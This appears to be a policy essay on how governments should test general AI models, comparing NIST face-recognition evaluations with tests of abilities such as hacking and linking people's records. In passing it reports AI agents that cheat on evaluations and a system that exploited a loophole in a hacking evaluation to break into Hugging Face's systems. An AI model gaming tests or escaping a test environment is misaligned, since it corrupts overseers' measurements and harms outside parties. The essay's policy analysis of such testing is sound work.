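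A face recognition algorithm also does essentially one thing, so its score on mugshots is at least some guide to how it will do on other face searches. A general model can do tasks as different as writing software, summarising a court file and interpreting a video. NIST warns users of its new evaluation not to expect similar results on other data and tasks, and hopes that it will be able to generalise to some extent once it has many tests. Until then, a model's place in the table might be little guide to how well it performs in the use that matters most.

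For face recognition, the government also had millions of labelled photographs that private developers could not get. It has no comparable collection for most of what language models do. The Center used one internal test to rank the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but relied mainly on nine public benchmarks, which lack the protection of sequestered data.

General models can also interfere with the test. The Center has published research on AI agents that cheat on standard evaluations to get a higher score. Sometimes the test itself does damage. No face recognition algorithm has ever left NIST's computers, but *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes how a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a hacking evaluation and used it to break into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its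 test five days after Hugging Face had contained it.

These differences make scores for general models less reliable and the tests more expensive, but testing is still useful. Tests of some dangerous abilities have right answers. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, which is probably one reason public tests of hacking have advanced further than tests of persuasion.

### Would a test speed up a dangerous ability?

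Most of the people who want public tests count faster progress as a benefit. Whittlestone and Clark did, as did Anthropic. In June, the Republican senator Budd (2026) made a similar case to the White House in *CAISI Letter*, arguing that the Center should be allowed to publish because more of its research would strengthen the "competitive ecosystem for model and benchmark developers". If that is right, publishing a test of a dangerous ability could also help developers improve that ability.

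A confidential test avoids some of this because developers don't compete publicly for first place, but it still gives them feedback. The stated purpose of sharing results under the Center's agreements is to improve safeguards and evaluation methods. However, a company that learns why its model failed to break into a server could also use that information to make the model better at hacking.

How much a test speeds up progress depends on what else is driving it. Tests probably account for only a small part of the improvement in face recognition. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at programming, which usually makes them better at hacking too, so one more hacking test may add little. A public ranking would matter more for an ability that few customers want and few benchmarks cover, such as face recognition from drones before the government paid for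 it.

Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments could monitor surveillance technology without running a contest, by following published research and code on abilities such as recognising a speaker's voice or identifying the same pedestrian on different cameras. This would show which techniques were improving and which institutions were developing them, without giving developers a ranking to compete over. It would miss work that companies don't publish, including much of the work on general models.

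### A worked example: linking a person's records

Suppose a government wants to know how well general models can link one person's records across sources such as a property register, a court file, a fitness app, a forum account under a nickname and a leaked customer list. Each source reveals little alone, but together they could show where someone lives, what they believe and when they are away from home. An agency or company that could link records this way cheaply for everyone would have a file on each person without collecting any new data.

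The task resembles face identification. The probe is a record from one source, the gallery holds the records of N people from another, and the model must find the match or report that there isn't one. To test for false links, half the probes could be records of people who aren't in the gallery. A false link would put a stranger's debts or convictions into somebody's file.

Testers could not ethically use real people's records without consent. They could invent people, but the invented records may be more orderly than real ones and easier to link. Volunteers would give more realistic results, but only for a few hundred or a thousand people, as in FERET. A sensible test would use both invented people and volunteers, and check whether the models rank in the same order on each.

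Small gains in accuracy on single links can greatly increase the share of files a model completes. Joining five records into a file takes four correct links. If a model gets each link right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 66% of these files. At 99% per link, it completes 96%.

Cost matters at least as much as accuracy. If an investigator needs two hours to assemble one file, assembling files on a city of a million people would take two million hours, or more than a thousand investigators working for a year. This expense now protects most people better than any privacy law. If a model could do the same work for a dollar a person, the whole city would cost a million dollars. The test should report the cost per completed file and how long an investigator takes without the model.

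### Who sees the result

The testers could publish these results as a ranking, give them to a few officials, or instead test whether the models refuse to do the linking for people who shouldn't have it.

| | Public ranking | Restricted report | Test of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns what | Everyone learns which model links records best and at what cost | The developer and chosen officials learn the same, with details of failures | Everyone learns how often each model helps with forbidden requests |
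| Who could misuse it | Buyers who want to profile people; developers who want to sell to them | An agency that receives the report and wants the ability for itself | People looking for the model that is easiest to trick |
| Who must act | Nobody, unless a law says so | Nobody, unless the officials have a duty to respond | The developer, if customers or regulators insist |

A public ranking would give journalists, legislators and courts the same evidence that the agencies have. It would also help any police force or data broker choose the most capable system, and a developer could advertise first place. Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST and now runs an AI company, wants a public tier of tests beside the classified one. Agencies would then require evidence from those tests when they buy AI. He would start with defence against biological threats, child safety and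 proof of where synthetic material came from. In those areas, the buyer and the public mostly want the same result. But a purchasing rule based on record-linking ability would backfire, because an agency that wanted to profile people would ask for the highest score.

To answer the worry that publication shows adversaries what to evade, Taylor points to cryptography, where people trust NIST's standards because they are developed in the open. The comparison works for test methods but less well for results, because a published cipher still has a secret key to protect it, whereas someone who reads that one model is best at finding people can use that model.

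A restricted report avoids advertising the ability, but secrecy has drawbacks. Outside experts can't find mistakes in the test, a company can't easily challenge its result, and voters don't learn that the ability exists until somebody uses it on them. The people who see the report may also be those with the most to gain from the ability. The NSA is a reasonable choice to judge hacking skill because it has the experts, but it also breaks into foreign systems itself, so a result that warns it of a threat also shows it which tools it could use. An immigration agency that received the record-linking report would be in a similar position. Britain's police chiefs kept quiet for more than a year about a biased search they were using, and the record-linking report would be even easier to withhold because it would not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

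Publishing a test of safeguards is safer, since a good score means the model is harder to abuse. The testers would make requests that a stalker or fraudster might make, some of them disguised, and count how many the model carried out. The count depends on how hard the testers try. The Center has found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt, and it built a system that measures how much effort an attack takes. A useful score would be the number of hours needed to get a forbidden file out of the model. The testers should not publish the tricks that worked until the developer has had time to block them.

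A more basic limit is that safeguards restrain ordinary customers, but not the company that owns the model or a government that gets a version without them. Developers already supply the Center with such versions. If anyone can download a model, users may also be able to train the safeguards away. Even safeguards that score well are therefore poor protection against a state, though they protect people decently against stalkers.

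For a state, the more relevant protection is a rule about use. A national security memorandum of June 2026 forbids using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. How far this reaches depends on existing law, which might well allow an agency to link records that it holds or buys legally.

The least bad arrangement for record linking is probably for the testers to publish their methods and the safeguards scores, keep the ranking and the detailed results private, and announce when any model passes a level fixed in advance, such as completing 95% of files for less than a dollar each. Would-be users would still learn from the announcement that a model can do this, but not which one. The private results should go to a body that does no surveillance and does not answer to agencies that do, with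 a deadline for a public response. The Center is a doubtful candidate while its staff report to the White House. The GAO, which works for Congress and has already criticised the FBI's testing of face recognition, would be a better candidate, although it can only make recommendations and would need staff who understand the models.
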